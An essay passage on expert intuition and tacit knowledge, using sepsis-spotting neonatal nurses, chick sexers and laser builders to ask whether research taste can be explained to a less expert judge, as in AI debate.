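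So if a researcher is skilled at choosing problems, something must distinguish the good problems, and a patient outsider could hope to find it. For example, interviewers found many of the cues that nurses used to spot infections in newborn babies, although the nurses couldn't describe them at first. On this view, a claim to have a skill that nobody could ever explain is a little suspicious, because the expert could only have learned the skill if there was a pattern to find.

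However, Kahneman and Klein's condition guarantees only that there is a pattern to describe in principle, not that anyone can describe it briefly enough for a judge to use. Anyone can say that a dog has fur, four legs and a wet nose, for example, but that list fits a cat almost as well. Polanyi would add that the list leaves out how the features fit together.

Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) tested whether written cues help doctors diagnose skin diseases. The doctors saw photographs, lists of the features visible in the photographs, or a list followed by the photograph. Every listed feature was present, but only some mattered for the diagnosis. Junior doctors were more accurate if they read the list before seeing the photograph, presumably because it pointed out things they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did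 worse with the list, whether they saw it alone or before the photograph. The list seems to have disrupted their own way of looking.

That is encouraging for a judge who knows less than the debaters, since telling junior doctors what to look at improved their judgment. But the doctors could then look at the picture themselves, which a judge of two untried projects can't do.

Kahneman and Klein also note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, though they could recognise that the intuition was sound "when led through it". Similarly, few people can quickly solve the paper's puzzle of finding a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, but everyone can see that *sky* is right.

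Debate depends on judges being able to do this, but chess makes it unusually easy. The champion can play out the next eight moves on the board until the advantage is obvious, and the weaker player can try any reply. These weaker players were also grandmasters. A researcher explaining a new direction can lead a colleague through the first experiment and what it might show, but she soon reaches a step that depends on the experiment's result. The colleague must then trust her on that step or use his own intuition, which may be no better.

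### Ten choices in a career

Tactical choices in research often meet both conditions reasonably well. A researcher who chooses between two ways of reducing noise in a measurement may know by the end of the week which was better, and she will face a similar choice next month. Her hunches about these choices deserve some respect even if she can't explain them.

Experts' intuitions don't always deserve trust. In Kahneman's first study with his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, said how many subjects they would use in various psychological experiments. They relied on intuition and chose badly, ignoring rules they certainly knew. One likely reason is that an experiment with too few subjects still produces a result, and the result itself doesn't show that the sample was too small. Kahneman and Tversky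 advised calculating the number instead.

Strategic choices are much worse for learning, because the verdict comes so late and by then also reflects the students, the funding and the competition. A simple calculation shows how little a researcher's record can prove. Suppose she makes ten yes-or-no decisions about research directions in her career, and each eventually turns out to have been right or wrong. If she is right with probability p each time, independently, her chance of getting at least seven right is

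P(7 or more) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, 9 and 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of ten. For someone who guesses, p = 0.5, and the sum is 176/1024, or about 17 percent. For someone with real skill, say p = 0.7, it is about 65 percent. The skilled researcher therefore fails to reach seven about a third of the time, and one guesser in six gets there by luck.

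The problem is worse if skill is rare. Suppose that 10 researchers in 100 have it and the other 90 guess. About 15 of the guessers and 6 or 7 of the skilled researchers will get at least seven decisions right. Most of the people with impressive records will therefore have been lucky, and they will probably have convincing explanations for their success. Telling the two groups apart with a 5 percent risk of error either way would take about 60 decisions per researcher. A researcher who makes two tactical choices a week would reach 60 in seven months, but at one strategic choice every three years she would need 180 years.

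The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that a researcher learns only whether each choice was right. A failed project may also show her quite clearly what was wrong with the idea, and she can learn from other people's projects. Kahneman and Klein think that fire commanders learned from fires they had only imagined or talked about, as well as from those they fought. But researchers hear most about successful projects, which brings back the problem of survivorship.

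Counting right answers is also crude, since one great success may make up for nine failures. This makes it even harder to judge people by their records, because the assessment of a whole career may depend on a single lucky or unlucky choice.

### What a hunch is worth

Where the two conditions fail, a researcher who says "I just have a feeling about this direction" gives a judge very little reason to agree. If she then builds a fluent argument to defend the feeling, and the judge can't check its main premises, the judge should be no more convinced than before. The argument should count only if it adds something independent of the feeling, such as a measurement or a calculation that the judge can check. This is harder to remember when a debater is good at telling coherent stories, because coherence makes people confident.

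Kahneman and Klein disagree about how far to trust such hunches. When McKinsey Quarterly asked them about big business decisions, including investments in research and development, Klein said that none of these involved a high-validity environment, but that there was enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence. He pointed out that an executive may feel strongly that a product has promise and never consider that a rival might already be ahead.

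They also disagree about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive work, such as preparing an aircraft for takeoff, but thinks they are less useful in ambiguous situations. A checklist is a set of steps to take if certain conditions hold, and it takes expertise to know whether they do. This is close to Ryle's point about rules. Kahneman replies that people need checklists most in uncertain situations, because a list may at least stop them from being overconfident. His own list would contain questions about process, such as whether several sources are independent or all repeat the same one.

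Kahneman and Klein both like Klein's "premortem". Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has been a disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. This lets people who would never criticise the plan in a meeting show how clever they are by finding its faults. In research, a premortem is a quick way to put tacit doubts into words, although Kahneman guesses that it will usually change a plan rather than stop it.

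### Objections to the two conditions

The conditions have held up well. Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus that expertise in decision making appears only under specifiable conditions. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, still explain differences in skill between professions by the kinds of tasks each involves. Most objections are about what the account leaves out.

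Recognition works best on things the expert has seen before. Peterson, in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, agrees that pattern recognition is central but adds that experts are also defined by their ability to adapt, often to patterns that are new to them. This ability matters a great deal in research, where a direction may be promising because nobody has tried anything like it. Kahneman and Klein say that real experts can tell when a case fits no familiar category. That might help a researcher notice an anomaly, but she would still have to decide whether to spend five years on it.

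Another objection is that people dismiss messy fields too quickly. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* argues that a field without neat, repeating problems doesn't necessarily teach the wrong lessons. Research directions differ in many ways, but a researcher who gets accurate feedback on them might still learn something general. She would need more examples, or a better way of comparing them, than someone who fights house fires.

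Klein's tradition usually relies on colleagues' opinions to decide who counts as an expert, which seems safe enough when those colleagues have all seen the same fires. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* warns that some recognised experts have no proven record and disagree with one another. In one study, expert auditors' assessments differed more than those of less experienced auditors. Researchers, too, mostly learn who has good taste by reputation, and the ten-choices calculation suggests that reputations may depend a lot on luck.

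Some psychologists have proposed a test of expertise that doesn't require knowing outcomes. According to *How generalizable is good judgment* (2017), an expert should at least judge similar cases similarly and different cases differently. A researcher who fails this test probably lacks taste, but passing it is much weaker evidence of having taste. Harvard School of Public Health's *Intuition and taste in the age of AI* notes that experience can train people on noise as readily as on signal, so that they mistake consistency for validity. For example, a supervisor who has rejected every project with noisy measurements for thirty years is consistent, but she has never found out whether she was right, because nobody ran those projects.

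## Interviewing neonatal nurses to find the cues they use

The nurses Kahneman and Klein describe worked in neonatal intensive care units, which look after premature and very sick newborns. They could tell that a baby was developing sepsis, an infection that spreads through the bloodstream, before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how.

The blood test takes 24 hours, and by then it may be too late to save the baby. A nurse who recognizes the illness a day earlier can save the baby's life if she can get a doctor to act.

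### Two nurses and one baby

In *The Power of Intuition*, Klein (2004) describes a nurse he calls Darlene, who had worked in neonatal intensive care for six years. She was training Linda, an experienced nurse who was new to newborns. Near the end of a night shift, Darlene walked past Melissa, a premature baby in Linda's care, and thought the baby "just looked funny". Darlene looked more closely, read the chart, asked Linda whether the baby had been lethargic, and woke the doctor on duty. He ordered antibiotics without waiting for a test. A day later, the blood culture confirmed sepsis.

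Linda had seen nearly everything that Darlene saw, but she had interpreted it differently:

| What both nurses could see | What Linda made of it | What Darlene made of it |
|---|---|---|
| The baby's temperature fell over four readings but stayed in the normal range | She was cold, so Linda turned up the heat | A fall can be the first sign of a fever |
| A small prick in her heel, made for a blood sample, kept bleeding | Linda didn't know how soon it should stop | A danger sign |
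| She was unusually quiet | Babies sleep a lot | Lethargy |
| Her belly was slightly rounded | Newborns often get bloated | She wasn't digesting her food |
| Her skin was mottled, with a faint olive tinge | Newborns change colour for no obvious reason | A possible infection |

Each of Linda's explanations was reasonable. Her mistake was to explain the signs one at a time, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose that 2 percent of the babies on a ward are developing an infection, and that mottled skin appears in 80 percent of those babies and 10 percent of the others. The chance that a mottled baby is infected is then

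(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14.

So a nurse who sees only mottled skin should usually expect a harmless cause. But if a second sign is equally informative and independent of the first, a baby with both has about a 57 percent chance of infection, and a third such sign raises that to 91 percent. Real signs of infection aren't fully independent, so the chance would rise less steeply.

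*Problem detection*, by Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004), includes Darlene's own account of the incident. She told the doctor that the baby had an unstable temperature and a funny colour, seemed lethargic and was still bleeding from the heel. He had not been watching the baby, but he could act on that list. The list didn't quite match what had first caught Darlene's eye, because she had checked the chart and asked about lethargy only after she was already worried. The doctor may also have known that when Darlene said a baby was in "big trouble", she was usually right. A judge in an AI debate might have a similar list of reasons without knowing anything about who supplied it.

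### What the interviews found

Beth Crandall and a colleague, Getchell-Reiter, published the main study of these nurses in 1993. They asked the nurses about specific incidents in detail and identified a range of cues and patterns. According to Kahneman and Klein, some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Melissa's falling temperature may be an example, since nurses usually worry about a fever. Someone who had learned about infection from adult patients could have seen such a sign and been reassured.

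Klein and colleagues put the number of nurses interviewed at 19. Crandall and Gamblian (1991) confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital, in a follow-up published before the main paper. They then created a programme to teach new nurses the early signs of sepsis, and the programme spread widely through the profession.

The evidence from the second hospital makes it less likely that the cues were unfounded beliefs particular to one ward. But nurses at both hospitals could be mistaken in the same way, especially if they trained from the same books. To find out how well a cue indicates infection, someone has to count how often it appears in babies who turn out to be infected and in babies who don't.

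### Why the interviewers avoid asking why

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) gave psychologists a strong reason to doubt that asking an expert why she made a judgment will reveal what it was based on. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

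Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation give a reason that would make sense of the choice, such as the knit or feel of the fabric, rather than finding the cause by introspection. An onlooker who had never touched the stockings might well suggest the same reason. This is a serious problem for a judge, because a made-up reason is likely to sound sensible when it comes from the same common beliefs the judge uses to decide what is sensible.

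The nurses' explanations may well have been better than the shoppers', because the nurses had a real skill, whereas the shoppers were choosing between identical things. But a nurse asked why she was worried may repeat the textbook description of infection. Klein and colleagues therefore ask people what information they remember using rather than why they made a decision.

### How the interview works

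Cognitive task analysis is the general name for structured interviews and observations that look for the cues and strategies behind skilled judgment. One review classified more than a hundred such methods. The interviewers in the neonatal studies used the critical decision method, which Klein's group developed for its work with fire commanders. A session can take two hours and has four stages:

1. The interviewer asks for a difficult incident from the expert's own experience, and she describes it briefly.
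2. They go through it again and build a timeline, marking the points where she changed her view of the situation or could have done something else.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she took it to mean, what she expected to happen next and what other actions she considered.
4. The interviewer then varies the story. Would a new nurse have noticed the same thing? What would the expert have done if the temperature had been steady?

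Laura Militello joined Klein's company in 1991 and used the method with fighter pilots, musicians and people skilled at removing laundry stains. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026), she says new interviewers often find it hard to get a suitable incident, and many struggle to finish the timeline before they start probing, which can jumble the account. The interviewer has a guide but no fixed script, because the next question depends on the last answer.

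The method still relies on memory. Klein and colleagues treat the interview accounts as a source of hypotheses, not as an accurate record of the incident. They also warn that some of what a person saw can be lost when it is turned into a named cue. "Mottled" is a fair word for Melissa's skin, but a student who has only read the word may not know how much mottling should cause concern. Darlene said that it is very hard to know the signs of sepsis "until you see them".

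Some evidence suggests that the accounts are stable, though a stable account can still be wrong. Militello cites studies in which people described the same incident the same way three and five months after the first interview.

### From a textbook list to a rule

Another study shows that interviews can turn neonatal nurses' hunches into cues a stranger could use. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses in three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a baby's bowel. Fourteen were highly experienced, and the other five had one to three years in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse described a case in which she correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked about a case in which she was wrong to suspect it and one in which she missed it.

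The timelines contained 117 stretches, each with its own assessment of the baby. Two raters separately coded a sample of 24. They agreed well on which cues the nurse had noticed and how concerned she was (a kappa of about 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on what she had done (0.50).

Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. These lists didn't help much, because almost every early sign also appears in babies who are fine. The interviews produced something closer to a rule. If a baby has one or two early signs in the gut, such as a growing belly or undigested food, the nurse starts to suspect the disease and watches for more signs. If two or more of these come with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she usually calls a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any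 late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, is an emergency.

A judge who had never seen a premature baby could follow that rule. But Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups' strategies, and suggests that two years may be long enough to learn them. It is also possible that the interviews captured only what any competent nurse knows and missed any further skill the best nurses have. The study can't settle this, because the hospitals' nurse managers picked the experts and nobody measured how often each nurse was right.

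### Thinking aloud and comparing cases

One way to rely less on memory is to have experts think aloud while they work. Surgeons are busy during an operation, so Dominguez and colleagues asked them to talk through videotapes of gallbladder removals. The surgeons discussed, among other things, how comfortable they would be continuing to operate through small cuts and when they would switch to open surgery. Klein and colleagues drew on the transcripts and interviewed three more surgeons in the same way.

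An expert who thinks aloud about a case without knowing how it ends can't adjust her reasons to fit the outcome. But an expert who recognises a problem at a glance may have very little to report, and for some skills, talking may disturb the judgment. Experts thinking aloud also leave out anything they find too obvious to mention.

Contrasting cases are better at bringing out cues that seem obvious to the expert. Darlene couldn't believe at first that Linda had missed the signs, so she might never have thought to list them if Linda had noticed them too. The contrast can also be within one person's experience, as when Militello asked the same nurse about hunches that were right and hunches that were wrong. If the nurse noticed a bloated belly in both cases, that sign alone can't distinguish the right hunches from the wrong ones.

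In *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) compared four interns, four senior trainees and six faculty physicians by interviewing them about children who had, or might have had, sepsis. The interviews produced 23 incidents. One important cue was capillary refill, the time that colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses on it. The doctors assessed it in different ways and had to use judgment, even though it sounds like a simple measurement.

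### Whether the training works

The team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital turned these incidents into six simulated emergencies for trainee doctors. They wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice beforehand, because cold hands and feet are a sign of poor circulation. An instructor spoke through the mannequin in the voice of an infant or an older child. Trainees watched videos of skin and had to decide for themselves whether it looked normal. One case looked like simple fluid loss until further information pointed to sepsis, and another was a heart rhythm problem that doctors could easily mistake for sepsis.

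So the designers used the interviews to decide what to show the trainees, rather than rely on telling them. Showing may be sensible for a cue like mottled skin, but an argument made only in words can't show a judge the cue.

The evidence that the training improves judgment is thin. Before the course began, 18 doctors each completed three sepsis simulations and recognised the condition in only 19 of the 54. Militello reports that the odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for experts, no advantage, or a disadvantage. Because the study compared experienced doctors with inexperienced ones, it could not show whether anyone had learned from the course.

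The hospital adopted the scenarios and runs them in 45 two-hour sessions a year, and its faculty report that trainees have become better at spotting sepsis. Staff in units that the trained residents did not cover later missed a series of cases. Militello calls this a natural experiment but concedes that nobody can be certain of the cause. Those units had different patients and staff, and the praise for the course comes from people at the hospital that built it.

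The effect of such training is hard to measure. Militello's team studied an app that teaches people to fix badly applied tourniquets, testing participants on two mannequins. Nearly everyone passed, including those who had not used the app, because the error was too obvious. The mannequins also didn't bleed, so some of the most useful cues were missing.

There is better evidence that other people can learn to do the interviewing. Militello and Hutton (1998) gave psychology graduate students a six-hour workshop on simplified interview methods, after which 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Independent raters judged that the students had obtained relevant and accurate information about how the interviewees think. In one of the simplified methods, the expert works through a made-up incident instead of recalling a real one, then answers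 questions about it. An interviewer could similarly ask a researcher to assess a new proposal and then answer questions about it.

### How accurately researchers describe their own work

David Feldon's studies suggest that researchers are no better placed than nurses to explain themselves, even though explaining is part of their job. *Experimental design and analysis strategies* (Feldon, 2007) looked at how people with different amounts of expertise design experiments and evaluate the results. It found that some people start with a strong prediction from a theory, some start with a complicated exploratory design in the hope that a pattern will emerge, and others run the simplest possible experiments one after another. These three general strategies came across clearly, but the participants left out at least 48 percent of the steps they had taken.

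An omitted step may not matter if the listener can fill it in. A cook explaining a recipe doesn't mention picking up the spoon, and a listener who knows how to cook won't miss it. But a judge who knows less than the debaters may not be able to fill in the missing steps.

Inaccurate explanations are a bigger problem. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, compared researchers' explanations with what they did as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. The explanations were largely inaccurate, especially where the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or sizing up a situation. Feldon points out that teachers of research skills usually rely on such explanations, which may be one reason students find the skills so hard to learn.

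These were tactical choices. Choosing a research direction takes at least as much abstract thinking, so there is little reason to expect people to describe it more accurately. Hamming's and Olah's advice may still be good, but it is weak evidence of how they choose their own problems.

### An interview about a research direction

Klein and Hutton (1995) tried these interviews on researchers. They interviewed 11 scientists and engineers who worked for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, covering 15 incidents in which someone discovered and dealt with an important problem. An interview about a choice of research direction could work in much the same way.

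A chemist might leave a well-funded project to study an odd side effect that her colleagues blame on contamination. Four years later, she might say she left because the new problem was more fundamental. An interviewer using the critical decision method would ask her to bring her notebook and emails from the time, and they would build a timeline. It might show that she lost interest in the old project one afternoon while looking at three failed runs, five weeks before she wrote the new proposal.

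The interviewer would then ask what she saw that afternoon. She remembers that the unwanted effect was the same size in all three runs, while the contamination she had dealt with before varied from batch to batch. She thinks a first-year student would just have seen three bad runs. If a fourth run had come out clean, she would have dropped the idea. The judge can now examine her reason, which is that the effect seemed too regular to be contamination. He can look at the three runs himself and ask another chemist how much contamination usually varies.

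As Militello did with the nurses, the interviewer should also ask the chemist about a hunch that led nowhere and a good direction she passed up. If she remembers two other suspiciously regular effects that both came from a faulty thermostat, a debater arguing against her next project would want the judge to know.

All of this produces a hypothesis about what she responds to, and someone still has to test whether the cue predicts success. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, combined interviews with a procedure for reaching consensus among experts when they designed sepsis training for nursing students. Consensus can remove one person's eccentric ideas, but it can't replace testing, because experts can share a mistaken idea.

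The calculation about mottled skin required both how often the sign appears in infected babies and how often it appears in the rest. Interviews about memorable cases provide some evidence about the first rate but very little about the second. A hospital can measure both because it usually learns within days which babies were infected, and it has new babies every week. Nurses learn from the same quick results, so their intuitions come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's two conditions.

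For the chemist's cue, the second number is how often a regular side effect leads nowhere. She has seen only a handful of such effects in her career. Other laboratories must have seen many more, but most probably fixed the thermostat or threw the samples away without writing a paper about it.

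## Chick sexing and laser building: what fitted on paper and what did not

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed an expert and found a cue for telling male chicks from females, a skill people thought took years to learn. They tested the cue by giving complete beginners one page of instructions. The beginners did at least as well as professionals on a set of photographs.

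Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb takes about a month to appear. In the 1920s, the Japanese found that newly hatched males and females differ visibly in the bead, a pinhead-sized bump just inside the chick's rear opening. A professional sexer gently turns the opening outwards, looks for about half a second, and sorts up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98 percent accuracy. The five professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed thought they had needed two or three months to reach 95 percent, and two to six years to reach their best.

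### One page of instructions

Biederman had looked at published photographs of the bead on and off for almost twenty years without seeing how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Once they knew where to look, the difference was simple. A male's bead bulges, while a female's is flat or hollow.

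Their instructions told readers to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above them. A male's bead would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Thirty-six students and academics first judged 18 photographs, nine of each sex, without learning which answers were right. Half of them then spent about a minute reading the instructions, and everyone judged the photographs again in a different order.

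| | Correct answers | Correct answers, weighted by how common each type of chick is |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Beginners after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The scores of beginners who didn't read the page fell slightly, from 59.0 to 54.1 percent. The instructed beginners also started making the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 photographs, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests the page taught them something close to what the professionals were doing, rather than a different method that also worked.

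The comparison is unfair to the professionals. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had ever worked from pictures. With a live chick, they can squeeze the bead and watch it change shape. All five professionals got one female wrong because the camera angle made her hollow bead look as if it bulged. Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it may fit those pictures better than it would fit new ones. The beginners also didn't have to handle a bird or work quickly.

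In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer needed about 97 percent accuracy (35/36) to break even. Someone who sorted 1,000 live chicks with the beginners' 89.8 percent accuracy would owe the hatchery $26.72, while a professional at 99.4 percent would earn $7.84. Hatcheries still rely mainly on this method, and according to *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare*, becoming an expert still takes years. But someone choosing between research projects doesn't need 99 percent accuracy. A page of advice that raised a funder's success rate from 60 to 84 percent would be extremely valuable.

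### What the sexers knew

Philosophers cite chick sexers as people who know something without having reasons for it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* repeats the story that nobody can confidently describe the difference sexers see. However, some of Biederman and Shiffrar's sexers said they looked for the bead, which they described as "round" in males and "pointy" in females. They also said they matched birds to remembered "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers need the types for the rare birds in which the usual difference is hard to see.

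In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) accepts that sexers often can't say how they reached a decision. He quotes one who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." But Horsey thinks this is no stranger than recognising a chair. He compares it to reading, where people feel they take in whole words at a glance. When psychologists asked people whether a word on a screen named a flower, they often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing.

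Horsey thinks sexers likewise rely on separate cues, even when they seem to see a chick's sex directly. Ordinary experience doesn't draw attention to the bead, which is why farmers kept poultry for thousands of years without learning the skill. A teacher has to point it out, and practice then makes recognition automatic. Horsey did no experiments on sexers and is arguing by analogy, but the single page of instructions supports him.

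He also tells a story about the limits of such recognition. Experienced birdwatchers can often identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". Once, a crowd gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it flew closer, they saw that it belonged to a very common species but had lost its tail.

### A laser that nobody could build from a journal

Scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s had plenty of written instructions, but these weren't enough. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which produces powerful pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. The following year, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though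 several had tried.

Everyone who succeeded in copying the laser had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working one. Talking to someone who knew all the details but had never built a laser wasn't enough. Collins heard of two attempts to learn that way, and both failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes one thing a visitor could learn by seeing a working laser. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, so someone working from one would naturally put the capacitor, which is large and heavy, on the bench. The wire from there to the upper electrode was then too long, and its inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

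Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found such precise machining impossible. Yet the electrodes that a third laboratory had filed roughly to shape using templates worked well, and so did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American laboratory had used.

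Some of the scientists also kept secrets. They let visitors look around and answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss something crucial.

Collins's result is striking, but it comes from a few laboratories in a field he considered unusually good for making his point. Even after a visit, many people went home, failed and had to come back. The result also does not show that adequate written instructions were impossible. By the time Collins published, an article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, although the laboratory began by telephoning the authors.

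### Silk thread and pork fat

A later case shows more clearly how such details get onto paper. It involves the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group in Moscow had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million, while Western laboratories never got above about 50 million. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group in Glasgow finally caught up. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, came to work with them twice. In June 1999, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

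The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber and set it ringing. If energy leaks into the thread or its clamp, the measured Q is too low. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire and a fairly long suspension. Checkhov used fine silk thread and kept the suspension as short as he could. He also accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time and let him try more arrangements. The thread had to be greasy, and he sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose. Some people's skin grease worked better than others', and the Glasgow group began to record in its notebooks whose grease was on the thread.

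Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group, published in English in 1985, recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also shows a very short suspension, but readers could easily take the drawing for a simplified diagram. The Glasgow physicists needed to see which details mattered. Once they had, Collins could describe most of them in a few pages.

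One of the Glasgow physicists couldn't write down the right amount of grease. He explained that the crystal wobbles if there is too much, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. He judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal. Similarly, Biederman and Shiffrar think people easily learn visual contrasts, such as bulging versus flat, but are slow and inaccurate at judging amounts, such as how curved something is.

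The Glasgow group said they learned patience above all. They used to accept a reading after a morning of similar results, while Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days. Knowing when a disappointing result deserves another week is a large part of tactical taste. Collins suggests that papers should report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, but a new sample now takes around 7 runs. Researchers would only have to keep count to provide such figures, and a judge could use them when deciding whether to continue a struggling project.

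The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep trying. They came to trust the Moscow results within days, long before they had seen a high reading themselves, because they saw how carefully the Russians worked. Checkhov left them a crystal, and they failed with it for three weeks before he checked his notebooks and told them it wasn't as good as he had said. That would have sounded like an excuse from a stranger, but they went on trusting him. Their trust turned out to be justified, but a judge who had only read the emails would have had little reason to share it.

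A group could also succeed without personal contact. In July 1999, an Australian group mentioned that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his early work, Collins treated everything that passed between laboratories in this way as tacit knowledge. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides it into three kinds according to why people haven't put it into words.

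*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins thinks much of what the laser builders learned from each other was of this kind.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do without the person being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Science may be able to describe it anyway. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist who is tipping over at an angle α, while moving at speed v, has to steer into a curve whose radius r follows

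r ∝ v²/α.

Nobody can ride by doing this calculation, but a robot with fast enough reactions might.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. The rules of a language are the standard example. Collins says machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He thinks we can't yet foresee how to make such knowledge explicit, but he doesn't claim that nobody ever will.

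Most skills combine these kinds of knowledge, which feel the same to the person who has them. In chick sexing, the shape of the bead was relational knowledge that fitted on a page, and handling the bird is somatic. Chick sexing involves little collective knowledge, because a chick's sex doesn't depend on what hatchery workers think, and two sexers who disagreed could check by cutting the bird open.

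### What argument could do for research taste

Much research taste is probably relational. A supervisor may dislike a project because two of her students have failed at it, and she has never mentioned this to the person proposing it. Debate suits this kind of knowledge well because a debater, unlike the laser builders, has a motive to volunteer what nobody asked about. But if neither debater knows that the length of a wire matters, someone would have to compare working lasers with failed ones to find out.

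Somatic knowledge matters more for tactical choices, such as whether to rely on a delicate measurement. A technician may be unable to explain how she gets the grease right, but the judge only needs to know how often she succeeds. A debater can tell him, for example, that she managed it in eight of her last ten attempts.

Strategic taste depends heavily on collective knowledge. A researcher who has spent years in a field knows which questions her colleagues consider settled and how much evidence they will want before believing a surprising claim. A debater can cite earlier cases, but a judge from outside the field may not be able to tell whether they are good comparisons. Researchers may still be able to infer some of these standards from a field's publication record without anyone having to state them.

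The laser builders had another advantage over someone choosing a research direction, because they could easily tell when they had succeeded. In the Physics Today interview, Collins says that the beam of a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He had also planned to study how physicists learned to build gravitational wave detectors, but in 1972 he realised that he couldn't tell which ones worked. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected the waves, and other physicists disagreed. They couldn't settle the matter just by repeating the experiment, because they disagreed about whether a good detector ought to find anything. Researchers can likewise disagree for decades about whether a strategic choice was a good one.

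### Objections to the classification

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that Collins often classifies tasks rather than anyone's knowledge of them. Some early laser builders used a short wire only because they had copied a laser that had one. Thornton asks in what sense this was tacit *knowledge* if nobody knew that the length mattered. He also finds it odd that a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit because someone has built a robot that can ride.

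Thornton seems right about the wire, which matters in practice because no interview would have revealed a fact that nobody had noticed. The robot is less of a problem for legibility. If an engineer can describe what the cyclist does, a judge can examine that description regardless of what the cyclist knows.

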